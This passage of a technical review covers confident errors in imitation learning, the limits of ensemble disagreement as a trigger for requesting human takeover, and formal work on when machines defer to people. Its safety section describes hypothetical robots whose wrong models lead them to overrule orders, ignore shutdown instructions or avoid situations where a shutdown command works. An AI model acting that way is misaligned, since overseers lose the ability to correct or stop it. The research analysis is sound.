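| Ordinary behaviour cloning | 0.0009 | 293 |
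| Cloning with the second network | 0.0095 | 683 |
| Expert | – | 1,780 |

The better policy had about ten times the held-out error, so anyone choosing by that measure would pick the policy that copies. The same problem could affect a gate whose threshold comes from demonstrations, as in the highway experiment and Diff-DAgger, because copying looks accurate on demonstrations.

DAgger also worked when it had enough labels. On a two-legged walking robot, ordinary cloning scored a reward of 592, while the expert scored 2,428. DAgger scored 701 with 100 expert queries and 2,170 with 1,000. Wen and colleagues' remedy scored 1,296 without any queries.

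### When the expert's labels are necessary

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, attribute these failures to an input shift that the learner itself causes, because each action affects the next observation, rather than to causal confusion. They argue that the learner in de Haan and colleagues' experiments could observe everything that mattered, so enough varied data and a flexible enough policy should recover the expert's rule. They repeated experiments in which cloning had done badly, including de Haan and colleagues', with stronger optimisation and different kinds of model, and report reasonable results. They accept that even unlimited data won't help if something the learner can't observe influences the expert.

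Their analysis predicts when a learner needs more help from the expert. If the policy can represent the expert's rule exactly, more demonstrations are enough. If it can't, the answer depends on whether the expert ever visited the situations that the learner gets into. Let *C* be the largest factor by which any situation is more common in the learner's runs than in the expert's. The expected number of extra mistakes in *T* steps is then at most

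the smaller of *T* · *C* · ε and *T*² · ε

where ε is the error rate on the demonstrations. In the traffic-light example, being stopped at a green light accounts for 1 step in 100 of the recording and 40 in 100 of the copying policy's run, so *C* is 40. With *T* at 100 and ε at 0.01, the limit is 40 mistakes, which is exactly how many the policy makes.

This case can be fixed without new labels, because the recording contains the right action for a stopped car at a green light. If training counts that step 40 times and weights the other steps by the same rule, copying has an error rate of 40%, and training selects the policy that responds to the traffic light. Spencer and colleagues propose several such methods. These methods need a simulator to run the learner in, because the learner's own runs show which steps deserve more weight.

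No weighting helps if the expert never visited the situation. A recording of a careful driver has no frame in which the car approaches a pedestrian at full speed from two metres away. Someone has to label the situations the learner reaches, unless the policy can learn the expert's rule exactly from the situations the expert visited.

### A million episodes and the same shortcut

More demonstrations help only if they separate the false cue from the true cause. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million robot episodes from many separate datasets. When instructed to put a spoon on a towel in a simulator, all three consistently picked up a Coke can instead. The spoon task appears in one of the datasets and the can task only in another. Xing and colleagues attribute such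 errors to shortcuts, where a policy relies on something like the background or camera angle and ignores the instruction.

They reproduced the effect on a real robot. They fine-tuned a policy called π₀ on one task filmed from one viewpoint and a second task filmed from another. When they asked for the second task from the first viewpoint, the robot did the first task.

Their mathematical model explains why size alone doesn't help. Suppose two equally large datasets have no viewpoints and no tasks in common. The strength of the association between viewpoint and task, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

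4 / (*H* + 4)

where *H* is the total variety within the datasets, measured in bits. If each dataset has one viewpoint and one task, *H* is 0 and the association is 1, however many episodes there are. If each has eight equally common viewpoints and eight equally common tasks, *H* is 12 and the association is 0.25. Even then, the viewpoint reveals which dataset an image came from and rules out half the tasks. The association disappears entirely if both datasets contain the same viewpoints and tasks in the same proportions. Where new data are too expensive, Xing and colleagues found that altering existing images to vary such details reduced the shortcuts.

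### Asking the teacher what matters

A teacher can also tell the learner which cues to use. In Dai and colleagues' method, CIVIL, the teacher sticks small printed markers on the relevant objects and names them aloud during the demonstration. As the policy learns, the program hides everything else in each image and trains the policy's features to contain the markers' positions. Another network then learns to produce the same features from complete images, so the robot needs no markers or spoken hints after training.

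In a simulated task, the robot was trained to pick up a red block from demonstrations in which the block was always at the left or right of the table. When the block was in the middle, CIVIL almost always succeeded after 120 demonstrations, while each of the five competing methods succeeded less than 20% of the time.

Ten people then taught a real robot arm to put a cup under a coffee machine. In five minutes, they each gave about 11 ordinary demonstrations, or about nine with markers and speech. Dai and colleagues trained each method on seven minutes' worth of these demonstrations. CIVIL succeeded in over 77% of the tests and ordinary cloning in about 40%. The demonstrations included no deliberate false cue, because the other objects on the table were in random positions. Part of CIVIL's advantage may therefore come from learning faster with fewer irrelevant details, rather than from avoiding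 causal confusion.

Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (*GABRIL*, 2025) get similar information from an eye tracker, without asking the teacher to do anything extra. During training, they penalise the network if its strongest internal responses are to parts of the image that the expert wasn't looking at. They tested this on 15 Atari games, both unmodified and with the previous action printed on the screen, as in de Haan and colleagues' experiment.

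Printing the previous action lowered the score of ordinary cloning in all 15 games, by an average of about 30%, with drops ranging from 1% in Freeway to 64% in DemonAttack. On average, GABRIL scored 27% higher than ordinary cloning in the altered games and 13% higher in the normal games, so not all of the improvement comes from ignoring the printed cue. In 11 of the 15 games, GABRIL with the printed cue still scored lower than ordinary cloning without it.

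In a driving simulator, GABRIL improved on cloning by 8.2% on familiar routes and 8.5% on unfamiliar ones. Banayeeanzade and colleagues note that their method isn't designed for policies that infer the previous action from successive images. An expert can look away from a number printed in the corner of the screen, but not from the movement of the scene.

### The labels a silent gate does not collect

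The most general fix for causal confusion is to have the expert label situations that the learner reaches but the expert never visited. As with other missed errors, the learner doesn't get those labels if the gate doesn't trigger a takeover request.

Takeovers requested in other states may not help much either. Once the expert takes over, the previous action is again the expert's own, so the false cue predicts the next action as it did in the original demonstrations. In a 50-step takeover, only the first step follows an action by the learner. The other 49 mostly strengthen the pattern that caused the error.

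A system can also treat the lack of a takeover as approval. In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a small network learns to correct a large robot policy while a human operator watches and takes over when necessary. Whenever the operator doesn't take over, the small network trains on its own output as if it were correct. This is reasonable if the operator is paying attention, but if the learner's gate decided when to hand over control, the system would treat every confident error as a correct action.

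Guo and colleagues call causal confusion "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem", and it can arise in their own system. In that system, a small network learns the difference between the operator's action and a large policy's action. If the small network also receives the large policy's action as an input, it can cancel that action out and then has to learn the whole task from a few corrections. In a simulated task of placing a soft pad, the large policy succeeded in 57.5% of runs alone, 95% with the small network, and 40% when the small network also received the large policy's action. In many of the failures, the gripper hovered over the target, making small adjustments until time ran out.

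A gate that learns from failures can also pick up a false cue. In a *CUPID* (2025) experiment, a robot pulled a book from a shelf either horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, a white background was correlated with the horizontal pull, which misled the policy. Another method trained classifiers to tell failed situations from successful ones, but they appeared to link failure to the stacked book instead of the background. A gate that relied on such a classifier would ask for help at the wrong times.

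None of these studies reports a takeover gate's signal when a causally confused policy was wrong. The claim that the signal stays low is therefore an inference from the policies' accuracy on held-out demonstrations and from how gates compute their signals. The confidence measurements in CoinRun support this inference, but that learner was trained by reinforcement. One could test the claim directly by training an ensemble on Atari demonstrations with the previous action printed on the screen, letting it play, and recording its variance whenever its action differs from the expert's.

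## Ensembles whose members share a blind spot

An ensemble needs no examples of failure, and no expert has to answer questions while it runs. Designers often give each member different starting weights and its own sample of the demonstrations, drawn at random with replacement, so any one demonstration has about a 37% chance of being missing from a given sample. If a sharp bend appears in only one of 1,000 demonstrations, there is a 90% chance that at least one of five members never saw it. That member has to guess, and its guess will probably differ enough from the others' answers that a variance gate can fire. If the bend appears in 20 demonstrations, every member has almost certainly seen it, and their agreement means more.

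Training each member on a different sample of the demonstrations doesn't help when a false cue appears in all of them, because every sample contains it. To find out whether the members make the same mistake, researchers have to compare the members' disagreement with an error measured in some other way.

### Three predictors on a slippery floor

Khan and Šiljak made this comparison in a simulated task where a round pusher moves a T-shaped block. A fixed image encoder turns each camera frame into a list of numbers called features. Three networks each predict the next frame's features from the features of the last three frames and the pusher's position, velocity and actions. The networks differ only in their starting weights and training samples.

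The features don't give the block's position directly, so Khan and Šiljak trained a separate program to work it out from them. They could then measure each prediction's error as the distance in pixels from the block's true position, which the simulator provides.

In familiar conditions, disagreement among the ensemble's members was a fairly good guide to error. For predictions one step ahead, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.56, where 1 would mean that both put the predictions in the same order and 0 that they were unrelated. A prediction from the quarter with the largest errors had higher disagreement than one from the rest about 80% of the time.

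Khan and Šiljak then changed the simulated world partway through 200 rollouts. They compared each rollout with a control rollout that had the same starting position and actions but no change to the world. The table shows each quantity as a multiple of its value in the control rollout.

| Change | Error in the block's position | Gap between predicted and actual features | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
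| Slippery floor | 2.79 | 2.08 | 0.77 |
| Pusher grips the block | 1.45 | 1.30 | 1.07 |
| Sudden shove of 80 pixels | 11.2 | 5.08 | 1.00 |
| Different lighting | 1.04 | – | 1.13 |

Disagreement rose most when the lighting changed, although the block moved exactly as before. Error rose 4% because the program that reads the block's position was slightly less accurate in the new light. On the slippery floor, disagreement fell by about a quarter.

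The figures for the shove are from the step when it happened, before its effect appeared in the networks' input, so their disagreement could not have changed. Two steps later, when the displaced block appeared in the input of all three, disagreement was 0.74 times its normal level.

A gate whose threshold was set to trigger a takeover request in 5% of unchanged rollouts triggered one in 2% of rollouts with a slippery floor and 3% of rollouts with a shove. Making requests at random in 5% of rollouts would have caught more of these altered rollouts.

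Disagreement usually rises with how far the block moves, and the block moved almost twice as far on the slippery floor, so disagreement should have risen. To control for this, Khan and Šiljak compared only steps with similar movement, and disagreement fell in all five groups, to between 0.55 and 0.86 of normal. Disagreement also fell as they increased the friction between pusher and block, but the same check showed this was mostly because the block moved less, so they don't count it as evidence.

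### Motion that no member used

The encoder might have lost the evidence of a slippery floor, or the networks might have received it and not used it. Khan and Šiljak trained a small classifier on the same three frames of features. Given one slippery example and one normal one, it ranked them correctly 77% of the time, so the features contained at least some of the evidence.

They then replaced the two earlier frames in the networks' input, leaving the current frame and the action unchanged. In one version, both were copies of the current frame, so the block appeared to have been standing still. In the other, they came from a different rollout.

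On the slippery floor, the block had typically moved 46 pixels over the three frames, more than a third of its width. Hiding this motion changed the prediction error by less than 3% and raised disagreement by about 5%. Substituting frames from another rollout raised the error by 6% to 65% and disagreement by 24% to 28%. The networks therefore used the earlier frames, but made almost no use of how the block had moved between them.

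Khan and Šiljak doubt that a more varied ensemble would help, because different starting weights don't make a network learn to use information that was redundant in training. They think that training on several kinds of floor would very likely fix this case, but that it wouldn't make the networks learn about anything else that stayed constant.

They have not yet tested a more varied ensemble. Their argument is convincing for networks that differ only in their random seeds, but weaker for members that receive different inputs. A member given the block's velocity directly might well disagree with the others on a slippery floor, much as de Haan and colleagues' policies disagreed because some of them didn't receive the false cue.

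The experiment has other limits. It used three members, each trained for about 5% as many steps as the published model they were based on, and their error on held-out data was more than twice that model's. Better-trained networks might disagree by different amounts, although the published model also ignored the block's motion. All the results come from one task, and the networks predict what will happen rather than choose actions.

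### Predictions further ahead and less familiar actions

Some robots plan by predicting several steps ahead, using each prediction as the input for the next. Ensemble disagreement is less useful for this kind of planning. In Khan and Šiljak's task, the correlation between disagreement and error fell from 0.56 at the first step to 0.22 by the fifteenth. Across a whole predicted rollout, counting the steps ranked the errors as well as disagreement did.

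Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, studied longer sequences with a widely used model that learns to predict from images. They trained it on four simulated tasks, such as making a two-legged robot run, and measured how much five networks disagreed when predicting the model's next internal state. They had the model predict 50 steps ahead, then ran the same actions in the simulator to see where the robot would have gone.

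From unfamiliar starting points, disagreement within the ensemble began high and quickly fell to the level seen from familiar ones, while the imagined robot drifted further from the simulated one. Some fall was likely, because Berger and colleagues had chosen these starting points for their high disagreement. But the growing error shows that the predictions had not recovered. The model also overestimated the reward its actions would earn.

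Berger and colleagues' explanation is that imagined sequences drift towards situations that were common in training, where the networks agree, whether or not the real robot would end up there. Their evidence is a set of two-dimensional plots of the model's internal states, which they describe as observations rather than definitive findings. In Khan and Šiljak's model, by contrast, disagreement kept rising over 50 imagined steps, even as it became a poorer guide to error.

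The problem is smaller for a gate that receives a new camera image at every step. When Berger and colleagues updated their model with real observations, its predictions stayed accurate from familiar starting points and improved from unfamiliar ones.

Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, tested how well disagreement among networks predicts their error when the actions are unfamiliar. Five networks shared one frozen encoder, as in Khan and Šiljak's experiment, and predicted the movements of a simulated running robot. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.68 when the actions came from a policy trained for the task, but 0.03, indistinguishable from zero, when the actions were random.

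The networks could have disagreed strongly throughout and still produced a near-zero correlation. A gate would then have fired often but couldn't have picked out the worst predictions. Vakalis also measured error in the features, not in the robot's position, and an ensemble can be better at ranking feature errors than position errors, as it was in Khan and Šiljak's tests.

The result also depends on the type of model. In tests that mixed familiar and unfamiliar situations, the correlation was 0.78 for a second type and 0.42 for a third. Vakalis tried adding a measure of how far each situation was from the training data. This improved the ranking slightly in the first type but made it slightly worse in the other two.

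### Five imitators in a racing game

There is less evidence from ensembles of imitation policies. In the cup-carrying experiment described earlier, the members kept agreeing on the old destination after the expert chose a new one. *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (Petrazzini and Antonelo, 2026) provides a second case. Petrazzini and Antonelo trained five policies to copy an expert in CarRacing, a top-down video game, using either one demonstration or 20.

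Disagreement among the five policies served as a reward for another learner, not as a trigger for requesting help. This learner earned +1 on a step if the disagreement score was below a threshold and −1 if it was above, to teach it to stay in situations like those in the demonstrations. The threshold was the 98th percentile of the scores on the demonstrations, so a reward of −1 also shows roughly when a variance gate would have fired.

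The reward sometimes helped. With a single demonstration, the best policy trained with it scored 61% higher than the best purely cloned policy for one expert and 112% higher for another. However, Petrazzini and Antonelo used the true game score to pick the best point in training, and most of the gain had disappeared by the end.

One of the two types of learner tested always kept its actions within the permitted range. With this type, the disagreement score often stayed below the threshold even when the car was driving badly or leaving the track. The reward was then +1 on almost every step, so the learner could learn little from it. This learner averaged 794 after cloning 20 demonstrations from the better expert, but scored 267 after further training on the reward. Larger ensembles and wider networks didn't prevent such declines.

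These low scores look like shared blind spots, but some may come from the formula. The score is not simply the spread of the five proposals. For steering alone, it is

score = *a*² · Var(*a*₁, …, *a*₅)

where *a* is the learner's own steering action. If the variance is 0.04, a hard turn of 0.8 scores 0.0256, while a gentle turn of 0.1 scores 0.0004. The full formula also includes braking and acceleration, so a car that coasts off the track without using any of its controls scores zero, however much the five policies disagree.

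Petrazzini and Antonelo trained each version only once and didn't count how many errors fell below the threshold. Their results therefore show that a disagreement score can stay low while an imitator fails, but not how often this happens or how often the cause is a shared mistake.

### Why separate networks choose the same cue

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) found in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* that when several cues fit the training data, different networks often rely on the same one because it is the simplest. The paper measures a cue's simplicity by the number of straight pieces needed to draw the boundary between two classes.

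In one experiment, each example was a list of numbers. A single cut-off on one of these numbers classified 75% of examples correctly. Many of the other numbers could each identify the class perfectly, but this took six cut-offs because the two classes alternated across seven bands of values. The networks relied only on the first number, even though it was less accurate.

Ensembles of three, five and ten networks all stayed at 75% accuracy because their members got the same examples wrong. With only two classes, networks that are wrong about the same example must give the same answer, so measuring their disagreement doesn't reveal these errors.

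When all the cues were equally simple, however, each network relied on different cues, depending on its starting weights. A single network was right about 75% of the time. An ensemble of five did about 15 percentage points better, and an ensemble of ten about 20. Different starting weights can therefore produce useful variety, but not if one cue is much easier to learn than the rest.

Shah and colleagues found the same preference in images that combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of a car or truck. In training, a zero always appeared with a car and a one with a truck. Four image networks of different designs all learned to use only the digit. When the researchers replaced the photographs at random, the outputs hardly changed, so a network was about as confident about a zero with a truck as about a zero with a car. The members of an ensemble that combined all four designs would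 probably have agreed with one another.

These were artificial classification tasks, and cues in driving or robotics rarely differ so clearly in simplicity. But a dashboard light is easier to learn from than a pedestrian's movements, and that is likely to be true for every member of an ensemble.

### Training the members to disagree

If chance doesn't produce enough variety, training can reward it. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, proposed a method called DivDis, which trains one network with several output layers, or heads. Every head has to fit the labelled training data. The heads also receive unlabelled data from the conditions in which the system will be used, and training encourages them to give unrelated answers there:

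loss = errors on labelled data + λ₁ · dependence between heads + λ₂ · imbalance

The dependence is zero if knowing one head's answer reveals nothing about another's. The last term discourages a head from giving the same answer to every input. λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each term.

Suppose all the cows in the labelled photographs stand on grass and all the camels on sand. One head can learn to recognise the animal and another the background, because both fit the labels perfectly. They differ only on unlabelled photographs such as a cow in a desert. A person labels a few of the photographs on which the heads differ most, and the program keeps the head that gets the most right. Lee and colleagues normally used 16 labels, but sometimes one was enough.

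The same idea could apply to the robot that learned to reach for a cup beside a bowl. If training produced one head that follows the cup and another that follows the bowl, moving only the bowl by 20 cm would put their proposals 20 cm apart. A variance gate would then trigger a takeover request, and the expert's action would show which head was right.

This works only if the cup and the bowl are in different relative positions in at least some of the unlabelled images. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues tested how much this matters for DivDis and a similar method, D-BAT, in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023). They used images combining digits and vehicles, as Shah and colleagues had, and varied the share of unlabelled images in which the digit and the vehicle pointed to the same class.

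DivDis worked best when the cues matched in half the images, because it looks for unrelated answers. D-BAT trains each new network to contradict the earlier ones, so it worked best when the cues never matched. Each method lost up to 30 percentage points of accuracy away from its best mix. When the cues matched in every unlabelled image, neither method could tell the cues apart, and both did no better than guessing.

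Ordinary recordings of an expert are close to this worst case. In the traffic-light example, the previous action matches the right one on 99% of steps in the expert's recording, but on only 60% in the copying policy's own run. Unlabelled images from the learner's own runs would be much more useful, but collecting them requires letting the learner make the mistake first, preferably in a simulator.

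Good unlabelled data weren't enough. In Benoit and colleagues' standard tests, using the second-best network design or pretraining method instead of the best lowered accuracy by up to 20 percentage points. They could also choose unlabelled data that made one design succeed while another did no better than guessing. Using more than two ensemble members brought no meaningful improvement. These results assume that the best member is always chosen, so poor accuracy means no member had learned the right cue well.

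Training members to disagree can't help if none of the rules that fit the demonstrations is right. If every demonstration takes the cup to the old destination, every member must learn to take it there, even if the expert now wants it somewhere else. Lee and colleagues note that the members won't differ if only one function fits the training data. The method also fails if the camera doesn't show the feature that matters.

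Too much disagreement is also a problem for a learner-gated system. If two heads give unrelated answers to an evenly balanced two-way choice, they disagree half the time, so a gate that fired at every disagreement would request help on half the steps. The method is therefore more useful for finding the right head than as a permanent signal to ask for help. Both studies dealt with classification, so they don't show how many confident errors such an ensemble would catch in a robot.

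### Comparing the prediction with what happened

A system can also check each prediction against the next observation, but only after acting. In Khan and Šiljak's tests, with the threshold set for 5% false alarms, this check flagged 85% of rollouts with an 80-pixel shove, compared with 6% for ensemble disagreement.

Whether a warning comes too late depends on how quickly the harm follows. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) tested a simulated car that went 1.5 times as fast as usual in a slippery zone near an obstacle. The model had learned from 1,500 runs without the zone. Ensemble disagreement stayed below its threshold until the car crashed, and was no higher inside the zone than outside it. The prediction error jumped as soon as the car entered the zone, and a system using this error steered away in time.

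Their system uses recent prediction errors to set a radius *q* around its next prediction *p*. It then looks for the most dangerous state within that radius:

worst-case safety = minimum of *V*(*z*) over all *z* with ‖*z* − *p*‖ ≤ *q*

Here *V* is a learned estimate of how safely the robot can continue from state *z*. If the worst case is too dangerous, a backup policy takes over, but the same signal could instead trigger a request for an expert. Larger recent errors widen the radius, up to a fixed limit, which makes the system more cautious.

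Ensemble disagreement did detect problems in some of Cao and Bansal's other tests. In one task, a real robot arm had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the arm jerked suddenly, the ensemble detected the unusual action, and the system using it prevented many of the failures. When the camera images arrived late, the ensemble's disagreement score stayed low in the example shown, and that system prevented far fewer failures. Cao and Bansal's own system prevented many failures in both cases.

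In a simulated task where an arm places a globe on a shelf beside a vase, the ensemble had the opposite problem. Its disagreement exceeded the threshold so often that the backup policy kept taking over and the arm stalled. When the researchers disturbed the model's timing or delayed its images, this system had the fewest failures but left many runs unfinished.

Cao and Bansal acknowledge that their system only reacts to errors and gives no formal guarantee of safety. It can't undo a first step that does irreversible damage, such as letting go of a glass. A behaviour-cloned policy would also need a separate model to make the predictions, because it outputs only actions.

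Even with such a model, the prediction error would stay low if a causally confused car failed to brake for a pedestrian, because the car would keep moving forward as the model predicted. To catch that mistake before the collision, the system needs a separate estimate of danger, like *V*. Cao and Bansal trained their estimator on labelled examples of safe and failed runs. An ordinary ensemble doesn't need such labels.

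## What confident errors mean for deference based on self-assessment

A system that asks for help only when its own signal is high is safe only if the signal is high before every action that would do serious harm. Causal confusion and shared blind spots can both break that condition. A branch of AI safety research studies the closely related question of when a machine that is uncertain what people want has a reason to let a person stop it.

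### What a request is worth to the machine

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a game between a human and a robot. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human. It is considering an action but is unsure how much the action is worth to the human, who does know. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. Switching off is worth 0.

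Suppose that the action is worth +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, and that the robot puts the probability of its being right at *p*. The human blocks the action only if it is wrong. When *p* is at least one half, the robot compares

acting: *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

asking: *p* · 1 + (1 − *p*) · 0 = *p*

and the gain from asking is 1 − *p*. This is never negative, so the robot has no reason to bypass the human, and nobody has to program it to leave its off switch alone.

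But 1 − *p* is the robot's own estimate of the chance that it is wrong, so the gain from asking is smallest when the robot is most confident. If each request takes human time worth 0.01, the robot asks only when *p* is below 0.99. At *p* = 0.999 the gain is 0.001, a tenth of the value of that time, so the robot doesn't ask, whether or not its action is right.

Suppose that only 60% of the actions the robot rates at 0.999 are right. Acting is then worth 0.2 on average, while asking would be worth 0.59 after subtracting the penalty for asking. The robot loses 0.39 per decision by following a rule that would be optimal if its ratings were accurate.

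An unreliable human has the same effect as a penalty for asking. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability *h*, asking is worth *p* − *h*, and the gain falls to 1 − *p* − *h*. The robot then asks only if it rates itself as more likely to be wrong than the human. This is sometimes correct, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a driverless car that shouldn't let the toddler it is taking to preschool switch it off.

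Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the robot's beliefs match the distribution from which the true values come, which rules out systematic confident errors. Under that assumption, 999 in every 1,000 actions rated at 0.999 are right, and skipping the request is sensible. They warn that an overconfident agent will be "difficult to correct", but leave the effects of a wrong model to future work. They also show that designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. The loss from extra uncertainty grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from.

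### Robots with the wrong model

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that infers what a human wants from the human's orders and then decides whether to obey. A robot with a correct model does at least as well as one that always obeys, because it can overrule the human's mistakes.

That advantage can disappear if the robot's model leaves out a feature that the human cares about. In simulations, robots whose models lacked features disobeyed more often than they should have, and some did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models had extra, irrelevant features obeyed more often than those with the exact model, and still did better than a robot that always obeyed.

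In one of the paper's examples, three actions score −1, 0 and 1 on each of the robot's two features, so no weighting of the features makes the middle action the best. If the actions were slow, moderate and fast driving, the robot would overrule every order to drive at a moderate speed.

Milli and colleagues suggest a test for whether a robot's model is missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether its model could explain each one on its own. If too many orders fail this check, the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, robots whose models were missing features did better with this test than without it, and robots with complete models did no worse.

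Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes a robot that would pass such a test and still be wrong. The human repeatedly chooses the better of two actions, but the robot's model treats both as a single action, which the robot always carries out in the worse way. Under that model, the robot predicts the human perfectly, so it stops deferring and takes the worse action from then on. If the better action is shutting down, it ignores every shutdown instruction. The test fails because it relies on the representation that caused the error, as a gate does when its input features leave out the coin.

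Carey's main example is a programmer's sign error. A risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to the human, with equal probability, and a safe one is always worth 1. One robot in ten has the sign error and values the −50 outcome at +54. It takes the risky action whatever the human orders, because it values both possible outcomes above 1. The human therefore gets −50 in 5% of all cases, so the average would be −0.6 even if every other case earned the maximum of 2.

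Giving the human a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty robot treats the command as information about what the human wants, and no such information makes the risky action look bad to it. If the robot is hard-coded to obey the command, the human can achieve an average of 0.9. Even then, a faulty robot may find a way to avoid the situation in which the command works.

Carey built these examples to show that such failures are possible, so they don't show how common the failures are. They also don't contradict Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' theorem, which assumes correct beliefs. But the theorem therefore leaves out cases where something in the machine is wrong, and people want an off switch mainly for those cases. *Human Control* (2023) lists conditions under which a robot that learns a human's preferences will shut down when it should. One is that the robot knows everything the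 human observes, which would not be true of a learner whose features omit something the expert can see.

### When none of the robot's explanations fits

A robot could also monitor how well its model explains what people do. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, gave a robot arm a set of possible explanations for a demonstration. Each explanation was a different weighting of three features: moving efficiently, staying close to a table and staying away from a laptop. The model assumes that

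probability of a demonstration ∝ exp(−*β* · cost)

where the cost depends on the weighting. A high *β* means that the person's movement was nearly ideal under that weighting, and a *β* near 0 means that it looked random. If *β* is low for every weighting, the robot can stop and ask what the person wants.

This differs from ordinary uncertainty about the weights, which compares the explanations with one another and so assumes that one of them is right.

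Twelve people guided the arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to the table. When they tried to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave a high *β* for the correct weighting. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for, *β* was low for every weighting, as intended.

Bobu and colleagues then repeated the second task from a different starting position. Some of the movements that kept the cup away from the person now also happened to avoid the laptop. The robot attributed these movements to the laptop, with a high *β*. This confident error about what the person wants has the same cause as causal confusion, because two things occurred together in the demonstrations and the model included only the wrong one.

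The signal could also be low when the robot had the right feature. People asked to keep the cup near the table lowered it gradually, whereas the robot's formula gave a better score to lowering it to table height at once. The robot couldn't clearly identify the goal from one such demonstration, but it identified the goal correctly when it combined all 12.

Bobu and colleagues expect wrong explanations to be harder to detect when the robot has more explanations to choose from, because a wrong one is then more likely to fit by chance. Their remedy is much more human input, and more varied input, which a learner doesn't get while its gate isn't triggering takeover requests.

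### Proofs that a system will ask when it should

Several algorithms come with a proof that they will rarely do serious harm when acting alone and that their requests for help will become rare. Each proof relies on an assumption that rules out confident errors or limits the harm they can do.

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines a learner that must either make an accurate prediction or output "I don't know", which it can do only a limited number of times. Suppose the learner has eight possible rules for the expert's behaviour. It acts when all the remaining rules agree and asks the expert when they don't. Each answer eliminates at least one rule, so the learner asks at most seven times.

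The learner never makes a confident error, because the correct rule is on its list and no answer can eliminate it. When all the remaining rules agree, their shared action is therefore correct. This is a disagreement gate for an ensemble in which one member is always right. Without that member, the proof fails, and the remaining rules can agree on a wrong action, just as the five networks agreed on a steering angle of 0.30.

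Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, extend the idea to experts who don't always do the same thing in the same situation. Their imitator starts with a weight for each possible model of the expert and updates the weights after every answer. At each step it consults the leading models and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it:

P(take action *a*) = lowest P(expert takes *a*) among the leading models

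P(request) = 1 − the sum of these probabilities

If one leading model assigns a 90% probability to the expert braking and another assigns 20%, the imitator brakes with probability 20%, accelerates with probability 10%, and requests help with probability 70%.

The setting α determines how many models count as leading. If the correct model starts with weight *w*, it stays among the leaders for the whole run with probability at least 1 − α/*w*. As long as it does, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the expert would.

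Cohen and colleagues tested this on a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients. The clients leave if the recommendations stop matching their tastes. The imitator had 531,441 possible models and asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps. It asked on about 4% of the steps when a client wanted a recommendation. No client left in any of 20 runs.

The guaranteed limit on requests is much weaker than this result. It applies to the sum of the cubed request probabilities, and with this test's settings it is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which is too high to constrain a run of 32,768 steps.

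The proof also holds only if the correct model is on the list. In the traffic-light example, suppose every leading model has learned to copy the previous action and gives braking a probability of 98% when the light turns green. The lowest probabilities are then 98% and 2%, which add up to 100%, so the imitator never asks. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that in many real settings the list can't contain an exact model of the expert.

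### Assuming the worst

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that is cautious even where nothing in its experience suggests danger. The agent seeks reward instead of copying an expert, but it can defer any decision to a mentor. It considers enough models of the world to cover a large share of its belief, such as 95%, and chooses the plan with the highest worst-case reward across those models. If that reward is zero for every plan, it defers to the mentor. It also defers, partly at random, when the mentor seems likely to do much better.

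The proof relies on a pessimistic copy of the correct world model. The copy makes the same predictions as the correct model until some event that has never happened, such as a particular kind of crash, and then predicts zero reward forever. All experience before the first crash fits both models equally well. If the agent considers a large enough share of its models, the copy is always among them, and any plan that causes the crash has a worst case of zero.

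The chance that the agent itself is the first to cause the event is at most

(1 − share of belief considered) / initial weight of the pessimistic copy

If that weight is 0.0001, the agent must consider 99.9999% of its belief to keep the chance below 1%. It still asks for help only rarely in the long run, and it eventually earns at least as much as the mentor.

This agent doesn't need a warning signal for the particular crash or a description of it in advance. But its class of world models has to include the correct model and that model's pessimistic copies, so the class must be able to represent the crash. If the models can't distinguish a pedestrian from a shadow, none of them can predict zero reward for hitting the pedestrian and normal reward for driving over the shadow.

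### Limiting the cost of each mistake

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) begins with an impossibility result. The paper measures a learner by its chance of finishing a run without a catastrophe. In the worst case, any learner whose requests for help become rare is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in a long enough run, even if the expert never would.

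A run of a million steps illustrates their construction. Each situation is a random number between 0 and 1. This range is divided into 10,000 equal sections, each with its own correct action out of two possible actions. A wrong action carries an average catastrophe risk of 0.0025%. If the learner makes 1,000 requests, at least 9,000 sections have no label, and the learner can only guess there. It is wrong on about 45% of steps, so its chance of finishing safely is about 1 in 77,000.

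To get a positive result, Plaut and colleagues assume that the expert's policy belongs to a known class that isn't too complex. They also assume that what is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. If *x* and *x*′ are two situations, then in *x*

extra risk from using the expert's action for *x*′ ≤ *L* · distance between *x* and *x*′

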